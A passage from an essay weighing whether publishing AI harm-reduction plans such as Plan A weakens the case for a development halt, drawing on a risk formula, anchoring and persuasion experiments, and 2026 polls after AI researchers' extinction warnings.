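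Halt advocates can accept all of this and still argue that companies want cover rather than permission. A chief executive who has already decided to proceed still has to answer to legislators, journalists and staff, which is easier if he can say he is following the advice of people known for worrying about AI. Plan A is too demanding to serve this purpose, but a plan like Hobbhahn's, which sets a company back three months, might serve it well. Leahy and Alfour call it safety-washing when companies use safety frameworks this way.

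Redwood Research seems to have anticipated such uses, because it attached a note to its plan explaining that, unlike a safety framework, the plan isn't meant to let a company transparently justify its actions. Careful readers can learn from the note how to treat the plan, but a company's press office can quote the plan without it.

A company can also use its own safety framework as cover, and it controls the wording. Halt advocates therefore need to show that an outside researcher's plan gives the company more cover than its own framework does. It might, since outsiders are more credible, but a legislator who checked with the researcher would probably hear strong criticism of the company. The proper test of this premise is the record of what companies and governments have adopted, which is a separate matter.

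### Whether a halt becomes less likely

A halt would be extremely expensive, so a government will agree to one only if its leaders find the alternatives intolerable. Someone who has accepted a 15% risk has less reason to support a halt. This part of the third premise is close to common sense, and an analysis of Plan A gives it some support.

Plan A relies on the United States and China threatening to destroy the data centres on both sides if either cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* asks what China would do if the United States cheated. China could carry out the threat, at an enormous and certain cost to its own economy, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Carrying out the threat wouldn't help China win the race, because the Americans would already be ahead and could copy their models elsewhere before losing the hardware. Forethought concludes that the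 deal is stable only while both governments remain strongly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would pose an unacceptable risk of takeover.

So the *AI 2040* team has its own reason to want leaders to find takeover risk intolerable. If publishing Plan A led presidents to accept any risk below certainty, it would weaken Plan A as well as the halt. But the effect might be narrower: a president whose limit was 15% would see no need for a halt once Plan A was available, yet would still reject an unrestrained race that he thought carried a 45% risk. The third premise is more plausible in this narrow form, because it requires only that readers misjudge how much safety is enough.

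The strongest objection to the third premise is that a published plan might make a halt more likely. Governments could use many of Plan A's mechanisms to enforce a halt. The plan also gets people used to the idea that governments can control the pace of AI. Soares, who wants a full shutdown, thinks attempting Plan A could lead world leaders to a shutdown.

Some of the plan's opponents also already treat it as a halt. Zvi quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do". Larsen pointed out that the plan's pause comes only after AI has quickly reached the level of top human experts, but Tabarrok wasn't persuaded that the difference mattered. If sceptics hear a call for a slowdown as a call for a pause, the plan has hardly led them to think a pause is unnecessary.

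Halt advocates also make smaller requests. MIRI wrote in its communications strategy for 2024 that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, not just shift it, but it also asked governments and AI companies to install an off switch, which it called a "less dramatic request". MIRI evidently doesn't think that asking for less always makes people want less.

A halt advocate would probably answer that the off switch is a special case. Its only use is to carry out a halt, and MIRI asks for it while insisting that a halt is necessary. A harm-reduction plan, by contrast, gives a government something to do instead of halting.

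Commenters on Leahy and Alfour's essay debated the same point. One said that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and honestly campaign for $15 because it is more feasible, as long as she doesn't hide her preference. A halt advocate could object that a worker on $15 is better off than before and can ask for the other $5 next year, but if a 15% risk of takeover comes true, nobody can ask for more safety afterward. This is a good reason to care about the final level of risk, but it doesn't show that asking for $15 makes $20 less likely.

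Another commenter, who works in animal advocacy, said that no successful social movement had refused to compromise. Someone replied that AI is different because campaigners are asking people to save themselves, not to make sacrifices for others. The animal advocate answered that which tactics work depends on how many people already agree, not on how high the stakes are, and guessed that AI safety was much less far along than the climate movement. On this account, uncompromising demands suit a cause with broad agreement, so the same plan might help or hurt the push for a halt depending on how many people agree at the time.

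The third premise could also be true without the first two. A politician with no opinion about acceptable risk may back a harm-reduction plan because it is cheaper and lets her tell voters that she has acted. Evidence on shifts in the Overton window and on crowding out could therefore support halt advocates even if nobody mistakes the risk that remains under a plan for an acceptable level of risk.

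### How large the loss has to be

Suppose that publication does cost some of the chance of a halt. The fourth premise says that the cost exceeds the benefit, which is a claim about quantities, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Let:

- *h* be the chance of a halt if nobody publishes the plan
- *d* be the part of that chance that publication destroys
- *R* be the risk of takeover without a halt
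- *H* be the risk of takeover under a halt
- *s* be the average cut in *R* that publication brings.

*s* is an average that includes the many cases in which nobody follows the plan. The imaginary researcher's plan would reduce a company's risk from 45% to 20%, a cut of 25 percentage points. If publishing the plan makes the company only 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, *s* is a tenth of 25, or 2.5 points.

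Without publication, the world gets a halt with probability *h* and no halt otherwise, so the overall risk of takeover is:

*hH* + (1 − *h*)*R*

Publication lowers the chance of a halt to *h* − *d* and the risk without a halt to *R* − *s*. The overall risk becomes:

(*h* − *d*)*H* + (1 − *h* + *d*)(*R* − *s*)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the change that publication makes:

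*d*(*R* − *s* − *H*) − (1 − *h*)*s*

The first term is the harm. With probability *d*, publication turns a world with a halt into one without, and the risk there rises from *H* to *R* − *s*. The second term is the benefit, a cut of *s* in the worlds that were never going to halt. As long as a halt is safer than following the plan, so that *R* − *s* is greater than *H*, publication does net harm when:

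*d* > (1 − *h*)*s* / (*R* − *s* − *H*)

The right-hand side is the break-even loss. If publishing the plan reduces the chance of a halt by more than this, the researcher should not have published it.

Suppose that *R* is 45%, *H* is 5%, *s* is 2.5 points and the chance of a halt is 20% (every number in these examples is invented). The overall risk without publication is 37%. If publication didn't change the chance of a halt, it would lower the risk to 35%, a benefit of 2 points. Each percentage point taken off the chance of a halt adds 0.375 points of risk, so publication does net harm only if it lowers that chance by more than 5.3 points, over a quarter of the original 20%. It's hard to believe that one blog post could do that, though many plans by respected people might.

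If the chance of a halt is 5% and everything else stays the same, the break-even loss rises to 6.3 points. Publication can't lower the chance of a halt by more than 5 points, so the objection fails whether or not the first three premises are true. Even if publication made a halt impossible, the overall risk would fall from 43% to 42.5%.

In general, the objection fails if *s* is greater than *h*(*R* − *H*), the most that the chance of a halt could be worth. With these figures, it fails whenever the chance of a halt is below 6.25%. The objection can therefore succeed only if a halt is reasonably likely or the plan is nearly useless.

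Many of them do think the plans are nearly useless. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. A pessimist of this kind might put *R* at 95% and expect publication to reduce it by only 0.1 points, because few companies would follow the plan and it wouldn't help much if they did. With *H* at 5% and a 5% chance of a halt, the break-even loss is about 0.1 points, so publication does net harm if it reduces the chance of a halt by more than about a fiftieth.

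The illustrative case and the pessimist's case differ in the risk without a halt and in how much the plan helps. Changing one factor at a time shows which matters more.

| Case | Chance of a halt | Risk without a halt | Risk under a halt | Cut from publication | Break-even loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustrative, halt fairly likely | 20% | 45% | 5% | 2.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Illustrative, halt unlikely | 5% | 45% | 5% | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |
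| Pessimist | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Pessimist who thinks the plan helps | 5% | 95% | 5% | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Optimist who thinks the plan is useless | 5% | 45% | 5% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |

The break-even loss falls from 6.3 points to 2.7 if the risk is raised from 45% to 95%, and from 6.3 to 0.2 if the plan is assumed to be useless. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the plan would work and whether anyone would follow it. Two people could agree about how readers react to a 15% residual risk and still disagree about whether to publish the plan, because only one of them expects AI systems to help with alignment research.

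The benefit and the loss both depend on how many people pay attention to the plan, so they should be estimated together. A plan that nobody reads can't make a company safer or lead a minister to decide against a halt. In the first illustrative case, publication does net harm only if it lowers the probability of a halt by more than about two percentage points for every point it takes off the risk. For the pessimist, the threshold is about one point of halt probability per point of risk. A halt advocate can coherently claim that a plan is too weak to help anybody but influential enough to change government policy, though she has to explain why officials would read the risk figure while companies ignored the advice.

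### Omissions from the formula

The formula compares publishing a plan with nobody having it, but a researcher has other choices. She could give the plan privately to the companies that might use it. If that would achieve most of the reduction in risk, publishing adds only the rest, and the break-even loss is smaller. But outsiders can't correct a private plan or hold a company to it. She could also publish the plan with a statement that she would prefer a halt, which might avoid much of the damage without losing the benefit.

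The loss *d* could also be negative. If Soares is right that Plan A could lead to a shutdown, publication helps on both counts, so there is no tradeoff.

A halt might also break down, as Kokotajlo fears, and the single figure for *H* doesn't reflect this. Suppose this danger raises the risk under a halt from 5% to 25%. If a halt has a 20% chance of happening, the break-even loss then rises from 5.3 to 11.4 points, because losing a halt does less harm when the halt itself is riskier. Somebody who expects a halt to hold for decades will therefore find the objection much stronger than somebody who expects it to break down.

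The formula counts only takeover and leaves out wars over enforcement, the concentration of power in a few governments or companies, and the medical and economic benefits that a long halt would postpone. These don't all favor the same side, so including them could strengthen or weaken the case for a halt.

The formula's most serious omission is probably that it ignores how worlds that narrowly miss a halt differ from other worlds without one. It assigns both the same 42.5% risk. But governments that came close to a halt would have to be unusually worried about AI and unusually able to cooperate, so they might well settle for something like Plan A. If the risk in those worlds were 15%, Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe under Plan A, each lost halt would raise the risk by 10 points instead of 37.5. With a 20% chance of a halt, the break-even loss would then be the full 20 points.

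## Anchoring on a stated probability

The first premise is that readers draw a conclusion from a plan's residual risk, but a number can also anchor the judgements of people who draw no conclusion from it. Psychologists have studied anchoring for half a century, mostly with questions about geography, prices and prison sentences. If it works the same way for AI, a minister who reads "15%" in a briefing may shift her own judgement towards that figure, even if she knows that nobody meant it as a standard.

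### The wheel experiment

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among people who had seen it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

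Researchers often measure anchoring by dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors. Here that is 20 points divided by 55, or about 36%. A score of 0% would mean that people ignored the anchor, and 100% would mean that they repeated it.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust towards a sensible answer, but stop too soon. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed that asking yourself whether the answer could be 65% brings to mind facts that fit 65%, and those facts then dominate your estimate. A simpler explanation is that people take the number as a hint. That can't explain the wheel, whose number obviously had no bearing on the United Nations, but it may be the best explanation of what happens to readers of a plan. Kokotajlo's 15% is the considered opinion of somebody who has studied the question for years, so a reader with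 no view of her own ought to move towards it, and part of any movement would be ordinary learning.

The wheel result has held up well. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked 53 Berkeley students to estimate 15 uncertain quantities and used the spread of their answers to set a low and a high anchor for each. Another 103 students saw an anchor before estimating, and *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that their estimates shifted towards the anchors on every item. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four of these questions in Many Labs, a replication project with 36 samples and 6,344 people. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) lists the four as the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Everest and the number of babies born each day. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by roughly 1.2 to 2.4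 standard deviations. At two standard deviations, about 98% of the people who saw the high anchor would give a larger answer than the typical person who saw the low one.

### Professionals, and the limits of the effect

Anchoring also affects professionals. Northcraft and Neale (1987) showed estate agents a house and gave them information packs that differed only in the asking price. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Plous (1989) surveyed more than 2,000 people to test anchors on a question much closer to AI takeover, the chance of a nuclear war.

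| Judgement | Who made it | Anchors | Typical answers | Share of the anchor gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African share of UN members | Wheel participants | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 36% |
| Value of a house | About 20 estate agents | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,800 and $75,200 | 41% |
| Sentence for shoplifting | About 50 legal professionals | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 42% |
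| Chance of nuclear war | Survey respondents | 1% and 90% | About 10% and 25% | 17% |

Business students who valued the same house scored 48%, so the agents' experience helped them only a little. The professional samples are small, but Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) found a similar effect among 167 American federal magistrate judges. Some of the judges first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that a badly injured man's case was worth less than $75,000. They then awarded him about $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who hadn't seen the motion.

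Awards and sentences are especially relevant because, like a tolerable level of risk, they have no factual answer. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein (1996) asked students to act as jurors in an injury case and varied how much the plaintiff demanded. The average award was about $36,000 when she demanded $20,000 and about $440,000 when she demanded $5 million, but it rose only to about $490,000 when she demanded $1 billion.

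Anchoring is weaker outside the standard experiment, in which people have to compare the anchor with the true answer before giving their own. A reader of a plan doesn't have to make that comparison. Earlier researchers had reported that people would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no such effect when they repeated this kind of experiment with larger samples. A minister who only glances at a plan's stated probability may therefore not be influenced by it.

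Andrew Smith, Paul Windschitl and Kathryn Bruchmann (2013) found that anchors have less effect on people who know more about the subject. Anchoring should therefore be strongest in voters and politicians who have never thought about takeover. But as the argument about the first premise showed, a looser standard reduces support for a halt most among people who already take the danger seriously. These people are more likely to have their own estimate of the risk, so a stated probability should influence them less.

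Evidence that anchors affect the prices people would pay or accept is mixed. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for goods. Students with high digits bid up to about three times as much as those with low digits. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated a related experiment from the same paper, which asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect. Choosing a tolerable risk resembles setting a price, since people have to decide how much of something bad to accept in return for something good. Anchors may therefore not shift judgments of tolerable risk as easily as they shift estimates of Chicago's population.

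### Warnings and counter-arguments

If anchoring does affect readers, a warning may not prevent it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) told participants that a number seen beforehand can bias an estimate and asked them to avoid this, but the number still affected their answers. People don't notice the number's influence, so they can't tell how much to correct for it.

Asking for reasons against the anchor works better. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took an old car to 60 mechanics and dealers in Germany and told each one that they thought it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks depending on which figure they had heard. When the researchers also asked what spoke against that figure, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

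Shlegeris's preface is closer to the second method than to a simple warning. He gives readers reasons why nobody should impose a 10–20% risk, rather than asking them to ignore the figure. Readers of a plan would still have to use those reasons, whereas the car experts had to produce their own. Officials might produce their own if a briefing asked them to list reasons against accepting the residual risk before they discussed the plan.

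### Estimates and limits

A published 15% probability of takeover could affect both a reader's own estimate of that probability and the highest risk she would accept (her limit). The objection to harm-reduction plans is about limits, but nearly all the experiments that bear on catastrophe are about estimates.

In a hypothetical example, one reader thinks there is a 1% chance of takeover and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Seeing a stated probability of 15% moves each of them a fifth of the way towards it, so the first reader's estimate rises to 3.8% and the second's falls to 75%. An experimenter would record anchoring in both cases, but neither change is evidence that the reader has become more willing to accept a takeover.

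The shift toward 15% could even help advocates of a halt to AI development. Suppose both readers want a halt whenever their estimate exceeds 2%. The first reader was content to let development continue when her estimate was 1%, but at 3.8% she wants a halt. The second reader wants a halt as much at 75% as at 90%, so the shift adds one supporter of a halt and loses none.

A halt loses support only if the stated probability changes the risk readers will accept more than it changes their estimates of the risk. Suppose a third reader estimates the risk at 4% but would accept at most 2%, and so begins in favour of a halt.

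| What moves a fifth of the way to 15% | Estimate | Limit | What the reader wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4% | 2% | A halt |
| Only the estimate | 6.2% | 2% | A halt |
| Both | 6.2% | 4.6% | A halt |
| Only the limit | 4% | 4.6% | Development to continue |

If a reader's estimate of the risk and the limit on what they would accept both move the same fraction of the way toward the stated probability, the gap between them shrinks but the larger one stays larger. Whatever the starting numbers, the reader never changes their mind about whether the risk is acceptable. To show that anchoring harms the case for a halt, halt advocates therefore need evidence that limits are easier to move than estimates. Shlegeris's shifted reference point is an example of this.

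An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to read the same plan with a stated residual risk of 1%, a stated risk of 15% or no figure, then asking for their own risk estimate, the highest risk they would accept and whether they support a halt. Another group should read no plan, because a recommendation might raise the risk people accept even without a figure. It would be direct evidence for the objection if the 15% group accepted higher risks than the 1% group and supported a halt less than people in the 1% group who gave the same estimate. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts long enough to matter in politics.

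### How firm estimates of extinction are

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the public's estimates of extinction risk can change enormously. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a survey it ran alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. Asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave the same people examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

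| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", with examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so the result doesn't show what odds alone would do. The examples evidently mattered, because when the institute removed the lowest ones in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger notes that these people may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very small.

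Officials show the same vagueness. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, then offered about 15%, which is also Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A. Her answer suggests that a high probability can sound reassuring to a capable official even when they aren't reading a harm-reduction plan.

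People who have studied the question move much less. During the tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) spent months exchanging forecasts and arguments. The specialists' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, so seeing the specialists' higher figure wasn't enough to raise theirs. Karger is wary of reading much into the specialists' fall, which could reflect the news at the time. A later project brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk at about 25% and another at about 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged.

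Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the same survey to people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed both, the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% range to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. The audience also heard a talk and a debate, so the rise was due to persuasion rather than anchoring. It still adds to the evidence that estimates can rise in response to what experts say, whether or not people's limits on acceptable risk change.

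The public survey complicates Shlegeris's idea of publishing a lower target beside a plan's residual risk. Comparisons with familiar risks, such as dying in a plane crash, should make 15% look outrageous. But the same comparisons might persuade readers that the true chance of takeover is one in several million, and that neither the plan nor a halt is needed.

### What risk people say they would accept

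Surveys about acceptable risk suggest that most people start with a limit well below 15%. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay.

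These answers are good news for halt advocates. A ten-year delay is roughly what Plan A asks for, but the Australians accepted it in exchange for a residual risk of 0.5%, a thirtieth of Kokotajlo's 15%. The result doesn't show that they would reject Plan A. Someone who believed the alternative was a 45% risk might accept 15%, whereas the survey respondents were choosing between 5% and 0.5%.

The survey also gives some reason to think that people's limits on acceptable risk are flexible. Ninety-four per cent of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. Yet only half reject a 1% chance of catastrophe when it comes with large benefits. If everybody answered both questions, at least 44% expect aviation-grade safety but don't reject a risk thousands of times greater. They may have pictured a faulty chatbot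 in one question and the end of civilisation in the other. Either way, many people don't seem to have a single number for the risk they would accept, and a published plan might supply one.

Specialists haven't settled on a number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, consulted experts because it was unclear which thresholds governments should use. Economists have instead tried to calculate a limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. A government can use such a calculation to work out how much risk its values justify, but not to predict how much voters will tolerate after reading Plan A.

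### The reaction to Hubinger's 10%

The closest thing to a natural test came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low.

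Hubinger's figure was within the range of risk that harm-reduction plans leave, and he wasn't resigning. The public mostly didn't take this as a sign that the risk was acceptable, although people who treat experts' numbers as approval could have concluded that a serious safety researcher finds a 10% risk compatible with working at an AI company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views and that people outside the companies increasingly took such warnings as a safety alarm. Axios explained that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology, but that hardly anyone would tolerate those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

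International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was shocked. She also said that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies sold shares to the public. Someone who thinks a stated probability is marketing has no reason to adopt it as an estimate or as a limit.

Polls show only roughly how opinion changed. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from the previous autumn. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico within a week of the two posts, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question before and after the episode.

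| Poll | When | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | August 2026 | 36% thought AI was having a negative effect on society |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society |

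The 53% and 63% figures come from differently worded questions, so the rise is not a real before-and-after comparison. Somebody can see a moderate risk of an event without thinking it likely. The Reuters/Ipsos question stayed the same, but a three-point change could easily be chance if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 respondents. Other news also came out between the polls. Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed news of AI companies asking for a slowdown.

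YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. So people can react very differently to the same warnings without a single national figure showing it.

The Politico poll comes closest to measuring how much risk people will accept. In it, 48% of Americans wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but didn't favour a pause. Some of them may accept the risk, while others may doubt that a pause would work or be undecided. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which used milder wording, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. If the public had come to see a 10% risk as normal,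 people would probably have answered differently, but without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the risk they will accept has changed.

Hubinger gave the 10% figure as a warning rather than as part of a plan, and Coxon's post, which he was endorsing, told readers how to interpret it. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Coxon as writing that a rushed attempt at alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. The reaction is therefore good evidence that an expert can state a 10% risk without making it sound acceptable. It is weaker evidence about Plan A, because Plan A's readers see a similar number alongside a recommendation to go ahead under certain conditions.

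## Whether plans move the Overton window

A politician can find a 15% risk of takeover intolerable and still never mention a halt, because she expects her colleagues to laugh. A plan could therefore weaken the case for a halt just by changing which policies politicians dare to support, even if nobody changed their estimate of the risk or how much risk they would accept.

### Overton's yardstick

In the mid-1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed an explanation of what think tanks are for. Russell (2006) illustrates it with a yardstick standing on end. Every policy on an issue has a place along the stick, and at any time politicians can back only the policies within a certain stretch without risking the next election. A think tank that wants a policy outside that stretch should spend less effort on lobbying and more on changing public opinion,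 so that the stretch moves. Overton died in 2003, and his colleague Lehman recalls that the staff named the idea the Overton window.

Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could suggest small changes to home-schooling rules but could not suggest charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. As parents heard about alternatives in other places, charter schools became safe to support. The other edge of the window moved too, and according to Russell it became unwise to propose taking the new freedoms away. With AI, a halt might enter the window or "let the companies build what they like" might leave it, and either could happen without the other.

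Anchoring shifts a person's estimate of a number, whereas the Overton window depends on which policies a politician thinks other people will accept. A minister may start calling for a halt after three colleagues have done so and kept their seats, even if the minister's own estimate of the risk hasn't changed in years.

The best evidence that a policy is inside the Overton window is that elected politicians support it and stay in office. Polls are indirect evidence, and open letters from scientists are weaker still, since scientists don't have to win elections.

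### What a plan could do to a halt

Suppose officials have heard of only two policies, an unrestrained race and a halt, and respected researchers then publish a plan that falls between them. Halt advocates fear that officials will dismiss anyone who wants stricter limits than the plan's as a crank. But the plan might get officials used to counting chips and inspecting data centres, so that a halt would be a stricter version of something familiar.

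These predictions could both be right about Plan A, because AI policies differ in more than one respect. Plan A falls between a race and a halt in speed, but its licensing of data centres and tracking of chips require about as much government intrusion as MIRI's treaty. A politician who has accepted Plan A has therefore accepted most of the government controls a halt would need, and halt advocates only have to persuade her to stop sooner. That may be harder, though, if Plan A has convinced her that stopping sooner is unnecessary.

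Hobbhahn's plan is less likely to help. It requires a company to accept a three-month delay and requires very little of governments, so an official who gets used to it is not much closer to supporting a treaty.

### The pull of the middle option

Itamar Simonson (1989) found that a product tends to gain buyers when it becomes the middle option in a set, which he called the compromise effect. The best-known figures come from his later paper with Amos Tversky. They offered 106 people a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and the group split evenly. When they offered another 115 people the same two cameras plus a much more expensive one, 57% chose the mid-priced camera, 22% the cheap one and 21% the expensive one.

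Adding the expensive camera drew buyers away from the cheap one and helped the mid-priced one. If politics works like this, calls for a halt draw support away from a race and help harm-reduction plans, so people who write those plans benefit from the halt advocates who criticise them.

The objection is about adding the plan to a debate where a halt is already an option. Some supporters of a halt will prefer the plan once they hear of it, but that is ordinary competition. The compromise effect would hurt a halt in a less obvious way. The plan is the reckless option when the only alternative is a halt, but adding a race makes it the moderate one, so it should gain support at the expense of the halt. AI companies present a race as an option every day, and *AI 2040*'s own list of alternatives runs from a race to a shutdown, so Plan A will look like a compromise even to readers who never see it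 described as one.

Simonson also found that the effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others, as legislators do. But his explanation applies to people who aren't sure what they want. Someone who can't judge cameras is fairly safe choosing the middle one, because neither extreme is likely to be far better. It is less clear that people treat a 15% chance of catastrophe the same way, and no published experiment appears to have offered them this set of options for AI.

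Advocates of a halt could try to use the effect themselves by proposing something more drastic. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a demand to delete those models would make the treaty look like a compromise. MIRI would presumably dislike this tactic, since Soares wants people to ask for what they believe in.

The order in which people hear requests also matters. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated this "door-in-the-face" experiment with about 400 people in Germany and found similar rates of agreement.

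This again suggests that a call for a halt helps a plan. But in a second experiment by Cialdini's group, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request, apparently because the students no longer saw it as a concession. MIRI asks for the halt and other people publish the plans, so the plans may get little of this benefit.

For a plan to make a halt more likely, the smaller request has to come first. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road safety sign in their front gardens. Of those who heard only that request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving. Later studies of this "foot-in-the-door" technique mostly found much smaller effects, but this research is still the closest experimental support for the idea that a government that has agreed to inspections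 will find a halt easier to accept. Because the householders had actually put up the small sign, it also suggests that a government would have to act on Plan A, not just read it, for the effect to occur.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Social movements are a closer comparison than cameras, since they usually contain some groups that want more change and others that want less. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s and argued that radical groups had brought the moderate ones more money from white donors. He called this the radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative, if the public lumps the groups together and turns against all of them.

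Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Some read that the group held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate animal rights group. The second experiment did the same with climate groups.

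Support for the moderate climate group was 73 points when the other group threw stones and damaged property, and 69 when the other group marched peacefully. The 4-point difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the same size as the effect in the animal rights experiment. Simpson and colleagues point out that people read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger.

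The radical group's demands made no such difference. A peaceful group that wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year did no more for the moderate group than one that wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. This result matters most for AI because MIRI and PauseAI make radical demands but don't use radical tactics. On this evidence, calling for a halt does little to make a harm-reduction plan look moderate.

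Radical demands also greatly reduce support for the group that makes them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end the use of animals for food. Participants gave these answers before reading about the second group, so the radical demand lowered support even without a moderate alternative for comparison. A halt may likewise seem extreme to many people whether or not anyone has published a plan.

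Both experiments test how radicals affect moderates, but the objection is about the reverse effect. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested both directions. In Britain, 485 people read an invented news story about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to green catering, and in the United States, 455 people read one about two groups opposed to fracking. The groups were either both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

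| Group and its neighbour | Support in the British study | Support in the American study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful, beside another peaceful group | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| Peaceful, beside a violent group | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Violent, beside another violent group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| Violent, beside a peaceful group | 1.86 | 1.91 |

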